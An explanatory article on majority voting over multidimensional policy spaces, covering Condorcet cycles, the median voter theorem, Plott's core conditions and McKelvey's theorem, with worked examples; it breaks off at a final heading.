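# Majority cycles in many dimensions: the Plott–McKelvey theorems and the status quo as a standing option

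## Majority voting, cycles and policies as points in a space

In social choice theory, the study of how groups turn their members' preferences into decisions, one option beats another if more voters prefer it than prefer the other. A majority cycle is a chain of options in which each beats the one before it and the first beats the last. A group with such preferences can keep voting without ever settling, because a majority always prefers some other option to the one just chosen. Three voters and three options are enough to produce a cycle. When policies differ in two or more respects, cycles are close to unavoidable. The economist Charles Plott proved in 1967 that majority rule almost never has an unbeatable outcome in such cases, and the political scientist Richard McKelvey proved in 1976 that, when there is none, a chain of majority votes can lead from any policy to any other.

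Since 2017 two computer scientists, Ehud Shapiro and Nimrod Talmon, have argued that groups can escape these results by keeping the status quo, the policy already in force, on every ballot and having voters judge each proposal against it.

### One proposal, then several

A yes/no vote on a single proposal already works this way, since a "no" leaves the status quo in place. Shapiro and Talmon (2017), in *Reality-Aware Social Choice*, call the status quo "Reality" and give the example of relocating a hospital. If there is one candidate site, voters who dislike it can vote "no" and the hospital stays where it is. If the organisers instead ask voters to pick one of several new sites, nobody can vote to keep the hospital where it is, and the organisers have already decided that it will move. Shapiro and Talmon argue that voting theory made the same omission when it moved from one proposal to many.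 Neither Kenneth Arrow nor Duncan Black, two of the field's founders, gave the status quo a distinct role.

The mathematician Kenneth May proved in 1952 that majority rule is the only rule for choosing between two options that meets four conditions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* lists. The rule must give a result for every possible combination of votes, treat all voters alike, treat the two options alike, and respond in the right direction when a voter changes sides, so that one switch is enough to break a tie. A supermajority threshold, a required share of votes above one half, breaks the third condition if it applies only to change. For example, a club that needs two thirds to amend its rules favours the rules it has. The club may intend this, just as a jury system may be designed to presume innocence.

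The trouble starts with a third option. Suppose three voters rank the options a, b and c as follows:

- the first voter: a, then b, then c
- the second voter: b, then c, then a
- the third voter: c, then a, then b

In a vote between a and b, a wins with the votes of the first and third voters. Between b and c, b wins with the first and second. Between c and a, c wins with the second and third. Each voter's ranking is consistent, but the group's majority preferences form a cycle. This is Condorcet's paradox, named after the French mathematician and philosopher who published it in 1785.

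A majority cycle can let the chair decide the outcome by setting the agenda, meaning the list of options put to the vote and the order in which the group votes on them. Suppose the group votes on two options first and then on the winner against the remaining one, and suppose voters vote sincerely, choosing at each step the option they prefer without thinking ahead. If a meets b first, a wins and then loses to c. If b meets c first, b wins and then loses to a. If c meets a first, c wins and then loses to b. The option that enters last always wins, so the chair can get any of the three.

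Condorcet's example, which Barnett translates in *The French Connection*, has 60 voters and three candidates, here called X, Y and Z. X is the first choice of 23 voters, Y of 19 and Z of 18. With the lower rankings Condorcet filled in, the majorities form a cycle, in which X beats Y by 33 to 27, Y beats Z by 42 to 18, and Z beats X by 35 to 25. A few pages earlier, he used the same first choices with different lower rankings. Barnett shows that Z then beats X by 37 to 23 and Y by 41 to 19, despite having the fewest first choices. This makes Z a Condorcet winner, an option that beats every other one. First choices alone therefore do not determine whether a group has a Condorcet winner.

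Condorcet proposed resolving cycles by discarding the result with the smallest majority and using the rest. In the cycle above, this removes the 33 to 27 vote for X over Y, so Y wins. His instructions for more than three candidates are unclear, and later readers have disagreed about what he meant. Changing how votes are counted also has limits. Arrow proved in 1951 that no method of combining individual rankings of three or more options into a group ranking can meet all of a short list of conditions that each look reasonable.

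### Policies on a line

Another way out is to ask whether voters' rankings are as unrelated as Condorcet's paradox allows. Duncan Black, a Scottish economist, did this in a 1948 paper. He assumed that the options lie in order along a line, as sums of money or numbers of years do, and that each voter has an ideal point, the policy they like best. Of any two policies on the same side of that point, the voter prefers the nearer one. Black called such preferences single-peaked, because a graph of how much the voter likes each policy rises to one peak and then falls. In *Duncan Black*, a summary of the paper, Vlek (2009) mentions the legal school-leaving age as a case where one would expect them.

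Take that case with five voters, whose ideal ages are 14, 15, 16, 18 and 19. Against any lower age, 16, the median, gets the votes of the people who want 16, 18 and 19. Against any higher age, it gets the votes of those who want 14, 15 and 16. It always has at least three of the five votes, so it is a Condorcet winner. By the same argument, when any odd number of voters have single-peaked preferences on a line, the median voter's ideal point beats every other policy. This is Black's median voter theorem. How extreme the outer voters are makes no difference, so 16 would still win if the person who wants 19 came to want 25. With an even number of voters, no policy beats either of the two middle ideal points or anything between them, but there is no outright winner unless the two coincide.

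Single peaks also rule out cycles. This is easiest to see when each voter prefers the policy nearer to their ideal point. In a vote between 15 and 18, the dividing point is 16.5, so the three voters below it choose 15 and the two above it choose 18. Any majority on one side of a dividing point must include the median voter. The majority therefore prefers whichever of two policies the median voter prefers, and its preferences cannot cycle because one person's preferences do not.

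The theorem does not guarantee that a real committee will arrive at the median. Aldrich points out in *Duncan Black* that the argument also requires an open agenda, on which anyone can propose anything at any time, and votes that are always between two options. Somebody has to move that the age be 16, and the chair has to allow it. Black was also clear that his result depended on single-peaked preferences. Without them, he wrote, the absence of a motion able to defeat all others is "by no means exceptional".

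### Policies on a plane

Many decisions do not fit on a line because they involve more than one issue. A budget sets both total spending and its division between purposes, and a party programme takes positions on economic and social questions. Voters who agree on one issue may disagree on the other. The simplest representation is a plane, where each policy is a point with one coordinate for its position on each issue. The set of all such points is the policy space, and each voter again has an ideal point in it.

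The usual assumption about the rest of a voter's preferences is that they are Euclidean, meaning that the voter always prefers the policy nearer to the ideal point, with distance measured in a straight line. For a voter with ideal point (v₁, v₂), the distance to a policy (x₁, x₂) is

√((x₁ − v₁)² + (x₂ − v₂)²).

Once we know the ideal point, we know how the voter would choose between any two policies. The voter likes all policies on a circle centered on that point equally, and prefers any policy inside the circle to those on it.

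This is a strong assumption, because it treats a gap on one issue as exactly as serious as an equal gap on the other and fixes how the two gaps combine. de Azevedo and Hennebelle (2026), in *Condorcet-Winning Sets and Peer Selection in Planar Metric Elections*, also consider voters who add the two gaps together and voters who care only about the larger one. The same ideal points can then produce different rankings. Some electorates cannot be represented by Euclidean distances at all. Four candidates allow 24 different rankings, but straight-line distances on a plane can generate at most 18 of them at once, and *Practical approach to 2-Euclidean Preferences* (2025) contains a set of only six rankings that no placement of voters and candidates on a plane can reproduce. The narrowness of the assumption is useful for studying cycles, though, because if majority rule produces them even among voters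 this orderly, they cannot be blamed on erratic preferences.

With Euclidean preferences, votes can also be counted geometrically. The perpendicular bisector of the segment joining policies x and y is the line that crosses the segment at its midpoint and at a right angle. Points on the bisector are equally far from x and y, and points on either side are nearer to the policy on that side. So x beats y exactly when more ideal points lie on x's side than on y's. In one dimension, the bisector is the dividing point in the school-leaving example.

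### Three voters at the corners of a triangle

Place three voters, A, B and C, at the corners of an equilateral triangle whose sides are 8 units long. Now consider three policies, one on each side of the triangle:

- P lies on side AB, 5 units from A and 3 from B.
- Q lies on side CA, 3 units from A and 5 from C.
- R lies on side BC, 5 units from B and 3 from C.

Each policy is 7 units from the voter at the opposite corner. The triangle's height is √48 and P lies 1 unit from the middle of its side, so P's distance is √(48 + 1) = 7. The other two distances are the same by symmetry. The table shows each voter's choice in each of the three possible votes, with the distances that decide it.

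| Vote | Voter A | Voter B | Voter C | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q against P | Q (3 against 5) | P (3 against 7) | Q (5 against 7) | Q beats P, 2 to 1 |
| R against Q | Q (3 against 7) | R (5 against 7) | R (3 against 5) | R beats Q, 2 to 1 |
| P against R | P (5 against 7) | P (3 against 5) | R (3 against 7) | P beats R, 2 to 1 |

The bisector test gives the same results. For instance, A and C are on Q's side of the bisector between P and Q, and only B is on P's side. A ranks the policies Q, P, R; B ranks them P, R, Q; and C ranks them R, Q, P. With Q for a, P for b and R for c, these are the three rankings of Condorcet's paradox, and here they arise simply because each person wants a policy close to their own ideal.

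P, Q and R may be badly chosen, and some compromise may beat all three and stop the cycle. Two concepts help to check this. The win set of a policy is the set of all policies that beat it. The core is the set of policies that no policy beats, which are those with an empty win set. In the school-leaving example, the core was the single point 16.

A prefers to P any policy inside the circle of radius 5 around A, B any policy inside the circle of radius 3 around B, and C any policy inside the circle of radius 7 around C. The circles around A and B touch only at P, because their radii add up to the length of side AB, so A and B cannot agree on a replacement. C's circle overlaps each of the others, and these two overlaps make up the win set of P. The overlap containing Q holds the policies that A and C prefer to P, and the other holds those that B and C prefer. Miller (2014), in *The Spatial Model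 of Social Choice and Voting*, calls such pieces "petals" and traces the difficulty of two dimensions to them. On a line, all the policies that beat a given one lie on the same side of it, but on a plane different majorities can prefer policies in different directions from it.

The core of the triangle is empty. The lines along the three sides have no common point, so any policy x lies off at least one of them. If x is off the line through A and B, the foot of the perpendicular from x to that line is nearer to both A and B than x is, so they vote for it over x. The same argument applies to the other two sides. The centre of the triangle, the obvious compromise, is about 4.6 units from every voter and loses to the midpoint of AB, which is 4 units from both A and B. A's own ideal point is 8 units from B and C and loses to the midpoint of BC, which is 4 units from each.

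A rival can win two thirds of the votes against the centre. According to de Azevedo and Hennebelle, when voters have Euclidean preferences on the plane, there is always a policy that holds every rival to at most two thirds, and for some groups of voters no policy does better. If the group required unanimity to change policy, no point of the triangle could be defeated, but whichever point was in force would then stay in force permanently.

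Black and R. A. Newing studied the case of three voters and two dimensions in a short 1951 book and, by Aldrich's account, found that a stable majority decision requires very unusual preferences. If C's ideal point lay on the segment between A's and B's, C would be a median voter and nothing could beat C's ideal policy. If C's ideal point were off that line by any amount, the proof above would apply.

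In this setting, *Constitutional Governance in Metric Spaces* (Shapiro and Talmon, 2026) offers the status quo as a remedy for cycles. It claims that "no cycling among proposals is possible" if voters compare each proposal only with the policy in force and never with another proposal. On the triangle, suppose that P is in force and the group considers Q and R. Only Q beats P, so only Q is viable. The group adopts Q without comparing it with R, which would beat it. But Q is now the status quo, and the group will eventually vote again. The question is whether keeping the status quo on the ballot can still prevent a cycle over repeated votes.

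## Proof: when majority rule has a stable outcome

Once the group reaches a policy in the core, every later proposal fails until somebody's preferences change, so repeated votes do no harm. Charles Plott's 1967 paper, *A Notion of Equilibrium and Its Possibility under Majority Rule*, explains why voters on a line always have such a policy but the three voters of the triangle do not.

### Plott's condition

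Plott's theorem requires each voter to have a differentiable utility function, but voters need not judge policies by straight-line distance. The function gives every policy a number, higher for policies the voter likes more, and changes smoothly from one policy to the next. At a policy x, the voter's gradient is an arrow pointing in the direction in which utility rises fastest. The voter likes a small change in policy if its direction is less than 90 degrees from the arrow, and dislikes it if the angle is more than 90 degrees. A voter whose ideal point is x has no arrow, since every change from x is for the worse.

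Suppose the number of voters, n, is odd and at most one voter's ideal point is x. Then x can be unbeaten only if one voter's ideal point is x and the others can be paired so that the two arrows in each pair point in exactly opposite directions. The proof has three steps.

1. Somebody's ideal point must be x. Suppose instead that all n voters have arrows. Choose a direction that is not at a right angle to any of them, which is always possible because there are finitely many arrows. Each voter gains from a small step either in this direction or in the opposite one. Since n is odd, the two groups cannot be equal, so a majority wants one of the two steps and x loses.
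2. The other voters must split evenly. Now n − 1 voters have arrows. If more than half of them gained from a step in some direction, they would be a majority of all n voters, and x would lose. The same limit applies to the opposite step. Every voter with an arrow gains from one of the two, so exactly half gain from each.
3. The arrows must match. Draw a line through x at a right angle to the step, so that half the arrows lie on each side, and turn the line slowly around x. When it sweeps over an arrow, that arrow changes sides. The halves stay equal only if another arrow changes sides the opposite way at the same moment, and the only arrow that can do so points in exactly the opposite direction. Every arrow therefore has a partner. With three issues a plane replaces the turning line, and the argument is the same.

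To prove the converse, that this pattern makes x unbeatable, we also assume that a voter who prefers a distant policy y to x gains from the first small step towards y, as is true of Euclidean preferences. Since no step is within 90 degrees of both arrows in an opposite pair, at most one voter in each pair can prefer y, and the partner then prefers x. The voter whose ideal point is x also prefers x. So y gets at most (n − 1)/2 votes, and x beats it. Without the extra assumption, the pairing ensures only that no nearby policy beats x. Miller notes that Black and Newing had anticipated the result in 1951.

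The smoothness assumption matters too. In *The Condorcet Dimension of Metric Spaces*, Lassota, Vetta and von Stengel (2024) consider voters on a plane who measure their distance from a policy by adding the gaps on the two issues, rather than by a straight line. Their argument implies that the policy combining the median position on each issue beats all others if it is available. In the triangle example, with side AB running along one issue, that policy is the midpoint of AB. Plott's theorem does not apply there because such a voter's utility has a kink, and so no gradient, wherever a policy matches the voter's position on one issue. The midpoint matches A and B on one issue and C on the other. The stable outcome therefore depends on all three voters measuring distance in exactly this way.

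### The test with median lines

With Euclidean preferences, each voter's arrow points at that voter's ideal point. Plott's condition is then that one ideal point lies at x and the others pair off on straight lines through x, with x between the two members of each pair. Their distances from x do not matter, just as the outer voters' distances did not matter on a line.

There is an equivalent test that does not involve looking for pairs. A median line is a line with no more than half of the ideal points on either side of it. With an odd number of voters, there is exactly one median line in each direction, and it passes through at least one ideal point. The three sides of the triangle are median lines, for example, because each has two voters on it and one to the side. A policy x is unbeaten if and only if every median line passes through x, as Miller shows:

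- Suppose a median line misses x. Fewer than half of the ideal points lie on x's side of it. As in the triangle, all the other voters prefer the foot of the perpendicular from x to the line, so x loses.
- Suppose every median line passes through x, and let y be any rival. Consider the median line at a right angle to the segment from x to y. Fewer than half of the ideal points lie on y's side of it. All the others are nearer to x, so x wins.

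The test also implies that an unbeaten policy must be somebody's ideal point. If all median lines pass through x, there are infinitely many, one for each direction, and each contains an ideal point. Only finitely many lines through x contain an ideal point other than x, so the ideal point on the remaining median lines must be x itself.

Davis, DeGroot and Hinich drew the stronger conclusion in 1972 that when Plott's condition holds, the majority ranking is the same as that of the central voter, whose ideal point is x. If policy y is nearer to x than policy z is, the median line parallel to the bisector of y and z passes through x and so lies on y's side of the bisector. At least half of the ideal points lie on that line or beyond it, away from the bisector. Since n is odd, the voters with these ideal points are a majority, and they all vote for y. Majority preferences therefore cannot cycle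 on the plane, for the same reason that they cannot cycle on a line.

### Five voters and one small move

Suppose five voters have ideal points at (0, 0), (2, 0), (−2, 0), (0, 3) and (0, −3). The first is at the origin, the second and third lie on opposite sides of it, and so do the fourth and fifth. Plott's condition holds, so the origin beats every other point. For instance, the first, third and fifth voters prefer it to (1, 1).

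If the fourth voter moves from (0, 3) to (0.1, 3), the fourth and fifth voters no longer lie in exactly opposite directions from the origin, and both prefer a small step mostly to the right and very slightly downwards. The second voter also wants to go right. The table compares the origin with (0.05, −0.0005).

| Voter's ideal point | Distance to the origin | Distance to (0.05, −0.0005) | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
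| (0, 0) | 0 | 0.0500 | origin |
| (2, 0) | 2 | 1.9500 | new point |
| (−2, 0) | 2 | 2.0500 | origin |
| (0.1, 3) | 3.0017 | 3.0009 | new point |
| (0, −3) | 3 | 2.9999 | new point |

The origin loses by three votes to two. The fifth voter gains less than a ten-thousandth of a unit, and would prefer the origin to any step in the same direction longer than about 0.06. The policies that beat the origin form a sliver about 0.1 long and 0.0008 wide.

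No other policy is unbeaten either, because an unbeaten policy would have to be some voter's ideal point. The other four ideal points are the corners of a quadrilateral with the fifth inside, and at each corner all the remaining voters would agree on a move inwards. The core is therefore empty. The origin would have stayed unbeaten if the fourth voter's ideal point had moved to (0, 1) or (0, 30), because its direction from the origin would not have changed.

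### How rare stable outcomes are

If an odd number of ideal points, three or more, are drawn at random from a smooth distribution on the plane, the probability that any three lie on one line is zero. With Euclidean preferences, Plott's condition requires three on a line, so the probability of a stable outcome is also zero.

Rubinstein (1979), in *A Note about the "Nowhere Denseness" of Societies Having an Equilibrium*, made a topological statement about preferences in general. A "society" is a list of the voters' preferences, and an equilibrium is an unbeaten policy. If the societies that have an equilibrium are nowhere dense, then any collection of neighbouring societies, however small, contains a smaller collection in which none has one. Rubinstein used the Kannai topology to define how close preferences are to each other. In *Stability of Decision Systems under Majority Rule* (1980), he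 wrote that earlier work gave the impression that "only strong conditions" produce an equilibrium.

The result does not depend on counting heads in a simple majority. McKelvey and Schofield (1987), in *Generalized symmetry conditions at a core point*, extended Plott's symmetry conditions to any voting rule. They stated them in terms of the gradients of "pivotal" coalitions, groups that can form a winning side with one part of the remaining voters or the other, however those voters divide. The two had also published limits on the number of issues a stable outcome can withstand, but Jeffrey Banks found an error in the proofs. Saari (1997), in *The generic existence of a core for q-rules*, then worked out the exact limits. Suppose q of the n voters must agree to a change. A core at some voter's ideal point can survive all sufficiently small changes in preferences if and only if the number of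 issues is at most

2q − n.

For simple majority rule with an odd number of voters, q is (n + 1)/2 and the limit is one issue. A larger q raises the limit.

One dimension is the exception because a line has only two directions. Every arrow pointing left is opposite to every arrow pointing right, so Plott's condition requires only equal numbers on each side of the median voter. If the voters shift a little, the stable policy shifts with the median and the numbers on each side stay equal. On a plane, arrows can point in infinitely many directions, so equal numbers are no longer enough.

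The same difficulty arises in large electorates. In *Conditions for Voting Equilibria in Continuous Voter Distributions*, McKelvey, Ordeshook and Ungar (1980) replaced the list of voters with a continuous distribution. A policy is then an equilibrium if and only if, for every cone of directions, the share of voters whose gradients lie in the cone equals the share whose gradients lie in the opposite cone. This condition holds at the centre of a disc if ideal points are spread evenly over it. But suppose a million voters are spread evenly over the triangle of the earlier example. The line from each corner to the middle of the opposite side halves the area, so it is a median line, and these three lines meet only at the triangle's centre. A line through the centre parallel to a side, however, leaves five ninths of the area on that side, so a small step from the centre towards the side wins about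 56 per cent of the votes.

The symmetry can be relaxed when two or more voters have their ideal point at x. Miller reports that x is then stable if fewer than half of the ideal points lie on either side of any line through x. Suppose that two of five voters want exactly x and the other three surround it in a triangle. Any change pleases at most two of those three, so it loses by at least three votes to two, even if the outer three ideal points move slightly. This could matter for a committee in which members of one party vote as a bloc, but the bloc has to agree exactly. If the ideal points of a two-member bloc differ, the usual condition applies again.

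### Even numbers of voters

With an even number of voters, a proposal can tie with the status quo, and a tie leaves the status quo in force, so unbeaten policies are easier to find. Four voters with Euclidean preferences on a plane always have one. If their ideal points form a convex quadrilateral, the point where the diagonals cross is unbeaten, because any change pleases at most one voter on each diagonal. If one ideal point lies inside the triangle formed by the other three, that point is unbeaten, because its voter opposes every change and no change can please all three of the others. Small moves in the ideal points can shift the unbeaten policy but do not remove it.

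For larger even committees, Saari's results depend on whether the core lies at a voter's ideal point. The table gives the largest number of issues on which a core under simple majority rule can persist under small changes in Euclidean preferences.

| Number of voters | Core at a voter's ideal point | Core elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Odd, three or more | One | None |
| Four | Two | Two |
| Even, six or more | Two | One |

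The entries show only that some electorates have a durable core. For example, if five voters have ideal points at the corners of a regular pentagon and a sixth has one at its center, the sixth voter's ideal point is unbeatable, because at most three of the six prefer any given alternative. Six voters placed at random on the plane may have no core.

Duggan (2018), in *Necessary gradient restrictions at the core of a voting rule*, shows how much asymmetry is possible at a core point when the number of voters is even. On a plane, for any range of directions narrower than a half-turn, the voters whose gradients lie in that range can outnumber those whose gradients lie in the opposite range by at most the number of voters whose gradient is zero. So if the core point is no voter's ideal point, the pairing must be as exact as in Plott's theorem, while if it is one voter's ideal point, an excess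 of one is allowed.

Because ties are allowed, an unbeaten policy need not be a Condorcet winner. *How sensitive are the results in voting theory* (Bhattacharya and Ciardiello, 2024) gives an example with five voters at (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1), (−1, −1) and (0, 0). The origin beats every other policy. If the voter at the origin is removed, the origin is still the only policy in the core, but it no longer beats every alternative. It ties with (0.5, 0), for example, because the two voters on the right prefer (0.5, 0) and the two on the left prefer the origin.

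They prove that this always happens when an even number of voters have a single core point in the interior of the policy space and at most one voter has it as ideal point. To beat every rival on a straight line through it, the core point must be the favourite policy on that line of at least two voters, the two in the middle. A voter whose ideal point is the core point can be one of the two on every line. In a plane, any other voter has the core point as favourite on only one line, the one at a right angle to that voter's gradient. Since there are infinitely many lines through the core point and finitely many voters, there are lines on which the core point does not beat every rival.

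If two voters share the core point as their ideal, it may or may not be a Condorcet winner. With two voters at (0, 0) and the others at (−1, 0) and (1, 0), the origin is a Condorcet winner. If the two who agree are at (0, 1) instead, their point is in the core but only ties with the origin. Bhattacharya and Ciardiello also quote three published works, including a well-known textbook, that state properties of the core without restricting the number of voters. These properties hold when the number is odd but can fail when it is even.

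### Reaching the core in several votes

A group whose status quo is (0.5, 0) therefore cannot move to the origin in one majority vote, even though nothing beats the origin, but it can in two. The policy (0.25, 0.25) beats (0.5, 0) by three to one, with only the voter at (1, −1) against. The origin then beats (0.25, 0.25) by three to one, with only the voter at (1, 1) against.

Bhattacharya and Ciardiello (September 2026) proved in *On accessibility of the core in mutidimensional spatial majority voting situations* that, under certain assumptions, there is always a finite chain of majority votes from any starting policy to the core. The proof assumes an even number of voters, at least four, who vote sincerely and have Euclidean preferences. Their ideal points must be distinct, with no three on a line. The core must be a single point in the interior of the policy space and must not be any voter's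 ideal point.

Under these assumptions the ideal points pair off across the core, and in a plane the line through each pair has equal numbers of the other voters on either side. A policy y off such a line loses to every policy strictly between y and its mirror image across the line, because the pair on the line and all the voters on the far side are closer to the alternative than to y. The group can therefore move from one pair's line to another's along perpendiculars. In the square, the diagonals cross at a right angle, so the second perpendicular ends exactly at the core. If no two lines cross at a right angle, each perpendicular brings the policy nearer to the core without ever reaching it.

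The last part of the proof deals with that case. The policies that the core does not beat form petals around it, which touch one another only at the core. If the group alternates between moves across two of the lines, each time stopping just short of the mirror image, the policy travels around the core, because two reflections make a rotation. Eventually a move would carry it from one petal to another, across a gap in which the core beats every policy. Someone can instead propose a policy in that gap. It beats the status quo because it lies between the status quo and its mirror image, and the core then beats it.

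Majority votes cannot lead away from the core in this setting either. If a proposal beats the status quo, at least one pair must contain a voter who prefers the proposal and another who does not prefer the status quo. The two sit on opposite sides of the core, so the proposal must be nearer to the core than the status quo is. Every successful proposal therefore moves the group closer to the core, which makes a cycle impossible. With an odd number of voters and a Condorcet winner, being nearer is also enough to win, but here it is only necessary. The group could adopt ever smaller improvements and never reach the core, so the theorem guarantees that a route to the core exists but not that the group will take it.

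The 2026 result contrasts sharply with McKelvey's theorem, under which a chain can lead anywhere when the core is empty, but its conditions are also demanding. On a plane, four voters can still meet them after a small change in their ideal points, because the two diagonals still cross. With six voters, three lines must pass through the same point, and moving one voter's ideal point slightly off its line breaks this condition. For larger even committees deciding two issues, the cores that survive small changes lie at a voter's ideal point, a case the 2026 theorem excludes.

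## Proof: how majority votes can lead from any policy to any other

The triangle example has no core, and neither does almost any other odd-sized group that decides two issues at once. Such a group has no policy at which its votes must stop. In 1967 the economist Gordon Tullock used an illustration to argue that this matters little, because cycles occupy a small part of the policy space and the votes would only circle among similar policies. Nine years later McKelvey examined the question systematically and found the opposite, that majority votes in such a group can lead from any policy to any other. Law & Liberty's *Federalist 10 and the Chaos Theorem, Part I* traces McKelvey's theorem to Tullock's article.

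### The theorem

McKelvey (1976), in *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control*, considered voters with Euclidean preferences over two or more issues who vote sincerely on two policies at a time. If the core is empty, then for any two policies x and y, a finite chain of policies runs from x to y, with each policy after the first beating the one before it.

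Since x and y can be any two policies, another chain leads from y back to x, and the two chains together make a majority cycle. The whole policy space therefore belongs to a single cycle. In the example with five voters, moving one ideal point by 0.1 emptied the core and so, by McKelvey's theorem, made every policy on the plane reachable from every other.

The chain can also end at a Pareto-dominated policy, meaning one for which some other policy is better for at least one voter and worse for none. Bhattacharya and Ciardiello quote McKelvey as writing that a suitable series of votes could end at any point, "even at Pareto dominated ones".

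### Why the votes can move outwards

The argument is easiest to follow when an odd number of voters, n, choose among policies on a plane. It uses median lines, which have no more than half of the voters' ideal points on either side. Miller gives the first two steps and the last in a slightly different form.

1. **One vote can carry the policy almost to its mirror image.** Let x be a policy off some median line, and let x′ be its mirror image on the other side. Take any policy z between x and x′ on the segment that joins them. The bisector of x and z runs parallel to the median line, on x's side of it. At least (n + 1)/2 ideal points lie on the median line or beyond it, so these voters are all nearer to z, and z beats x. The mirror image itself may fail to win, because voters whose ideal points are on the line are equally far from x and x′. A proposal just short of x′ always wins, however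 long the jump.

2. **Some mirror image is always further out.** When the core is empty, the median lines do not all meet in one point. No two of them are parallel, since there is only one in each direction, so some three of them form a triangle. Choose a point c inside it. Reflection preserves distances, so x′ is as far from c as x is from the mirror image of c. If x and c are on the same side of the line, x is nearer to c than to c's mirror image, and x′ is therefore further from c than x is. No point of the plane lies across all three lines from c. Wherever the policy is, one of the three lines will send it outwards.

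3. **The outward moves do not die away.** Reflect a policy in the three lines in turn, and then in the same three lines again in the same order. One round of three reflections flips the plane over and slides it along some direction. The second round undoes the flip and slides the plane again, so the six reflections together move every point by the same distance in the same direction. Repeating them takes the policy as far out as anyone likes. Each proposal must stop a little short of its mirror image, but the shortfalls can only add up, and the proposer can make them as small as necessary.

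4. **From far enough out, everybody prefers the target.** Suppose all the ideal points are within a distance R of c, and the target y is at a distance D from c. No voter is further than D + R from y. A policy more than D + 2R from c is further than D + R from every voter, so all of them vote for y.

The second step fails if there is a core, because every median line then passes through the core point, and reflecting a policy across such a line does not change its distance from that point.

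### Seven votes on the triangle

Suppose the triangle's corners are A = (0, 0), B = (8, 0) and C = (4, 6.93), and the status quo is its centre, (4, 2.31). The table shows where the policy goes if we reflect it in the median lines AB, AC and BC in turn, and then repeat the three reflections.

| Reflection | Line | Mirror image | Distance from the centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | AB | (4, −2.31) | 4.6 |
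| 2 | AC | (−4, 2.31) | 8.0 |
| 3 | BC | (12, 11.55) | 12.2 |
| 4 | AB | (12, −11.55) | 16.0 |
| 5 | AC | (−16, 4.62) | 20.1 |
| 6 | BC | (16, 23.09) | 24.0 |

The six reflections add 12 to the first coordinate and 20.78 to the second, which moves the policy exactly 24 units. They would move any other starting policy the same distance in the same direction.

To win votes, the proposals have to stop short of the mirror image. Suppose a chair who wants the policy (18, 2.31) stops 0.1 units short each time, and then proposes that policy in the seventh vote. The next table gives each proposal's distance from each of the three voters. A voter supports a proposal if it is closer to them than the one in the row above.

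| Vote | Proposal | From A | From B | From C | In favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (4, 2.31) | 4.62 | 4.62 | 4.62 | |
| 1 | (4, −2.21) | 4.57 | 4.57 | 9.14 | A, B |
| 2 | (−3.83, 2.31) | 4.47 | 12.05 | 9.09 | A, C |
| 3 | (11.83, 11.35) | 16.39 | 11.97 | 8.99 | B, C |
| 4 | (11.83, −11.25) | 16.32 | 11.88 | 19.79 | A, B |
| 5 | (−15.57, 4.57) | 16.22 | 24.01 | 19.71 | A, C |
| 6 | (15.74, 22.64) | 27.58 | 23.93 | 19.62 | B, C |
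| 7 | (18, 2.31) | 18.15 | 10.26 | 14.74 | A, B, C |

Every proposal passes, and the policy ends up much further from all three voters than it began, even though each voter is on the winning side in five of the seven votes. Votes 1, 2, 4 and 5, for example, each bring the policy closer to voter A by about 0.1 units or less. Votes 3 and 6, which A loses, each move it more than 11 units further away. The last vote, which is unanimous, brings it 9.4 units closer to A.

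The target is 14 units from the centre and every ideal point is 4.62 units from the centre, so the fourth step of the proof requires a distance of more than 23.2. The sixth proposal, 23.5 units out, is the first to exceed it. That distance guarantees a unanimous vote for the target, but the chair needs only a majority. B and C already prefer the target to the fourth proposal, so the chair could finish in five votes.

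All three voters prefer the centre to (18, 2.31). If somebody then proposed the centre, it would win and the group would be back where it started, completing a majority cycle of eight policies.

In each of these votes, the group compares one new proposal only with the status quo, as Shapiro and Talmon recommend. This rule does not stop the chain, because each successful proposal becomes the status quo for the next vote.

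### Other preferences and more issues

Straight-line distances simplify the proof, but the result does not depend on them. McKelvey (1979), in *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models*, assumed only that each voter has a continuous utility function and that no two voters' preferences coincide in any small region. Chains of majority votes then generally link almost any two policies, including Pareto-dominated ones. Exceptions require extremely restrictive conditions on the boundary of the set of policies in the cycle.

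The 1979 result also covers voting rules other than simple majority, provided that exactly one side wins however the voters split into two camps. Weighted voting qualifies if the weights rule out ties. McKelvey also drew a conclusion about group rankings based on majority votes. Suppose one policy ranks above another when a chain of votes leads from the second to the first but no chain leads back. Then, if nearly all policies are in the same cycle, nearly all of them tie.

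The theorem is often named after both McKelvey and the political scientist Norman Schofield, who wrote *Instability of Simple Dynamic Games* (1978). Miller thinks this confuses two different results. In McKelvey's chains the policy jumps at each step, whereas Schofield studied policies that move continuously, with a majority in favour of every small step.

In the triangle, A and B both want the policy to move from the centre towards the line AB, but their agreement ends at the line, where any move closer to A is a move away from B. A jump can cross the line in a single vote, but a continuous path supported by majorities cannot. Miller notes that with two issues, such paths stay essentially within the set of policies that are not Pareto-dominated. In the example, that set is the triangle and its interior, so no such path would reach (18, 2.31).

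Continuous paths can go much further when there are more issues. Schofield (1983), in *Generic Instability of Majority Rule*, gave thresholds for smooth preferences, which hold for almost all combinations of voters' preferences:

| Result | Odd number of voters | Even number of voters |
|---|---|---|
| The core is empty | 2 or more issues | 3 or more issues |
| Cycles are dense in the policy space | 3 or more issues | 4 or more issues |
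| Majority paths link any two policies | 4 or more issues | 5 or more issues |

With one issue fewer than the threshold in the last row, the policy space divides into finitely many regions, and majority paths link any two policies in the same region.

*Social equilibrium and cycles on compact sets* (Schofield 1984) shows that no cycles arise among neighbouring policies if the number of issues is at most the Nakamura number minus 2. The Nakamura number is the smallest number of winning coalitions that have no member in common. With three voters, the coalitions AB, AC and BC have no common member, so the Nakamura number is 3 and the guarantee covers only one issue. With four voters, a majority needs three members. Any three such coalitions share a voter, but all four together do not, so the number is 4 and the guarantee extends to two issues. This agrees with the finding that four voters on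 a plane always have an unbeaten policy.

In *Singularity theory and core existence in the spatial model*, Banks (1995) found an error in Schofield's and McKelvey's proofs concerning how many issues it takes for the core to disappear. For simple majority rule, the thresholds in the first row of the table still hold because they agree with the exact limits that Saari derived.

The correction matters more when a group requires a large supermajority. Saari found that if 30 of 35 votes are needed to change policy, a core at some voter's ideal point can survive small changes in preferences with up to 25 issues, and a core elsewhere with up to 26. The correction does not affect McKelvey's 1976 theorem, which assumes an empty core and does not depend on how many issues it takes to produce one.

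### A path is not a prediction

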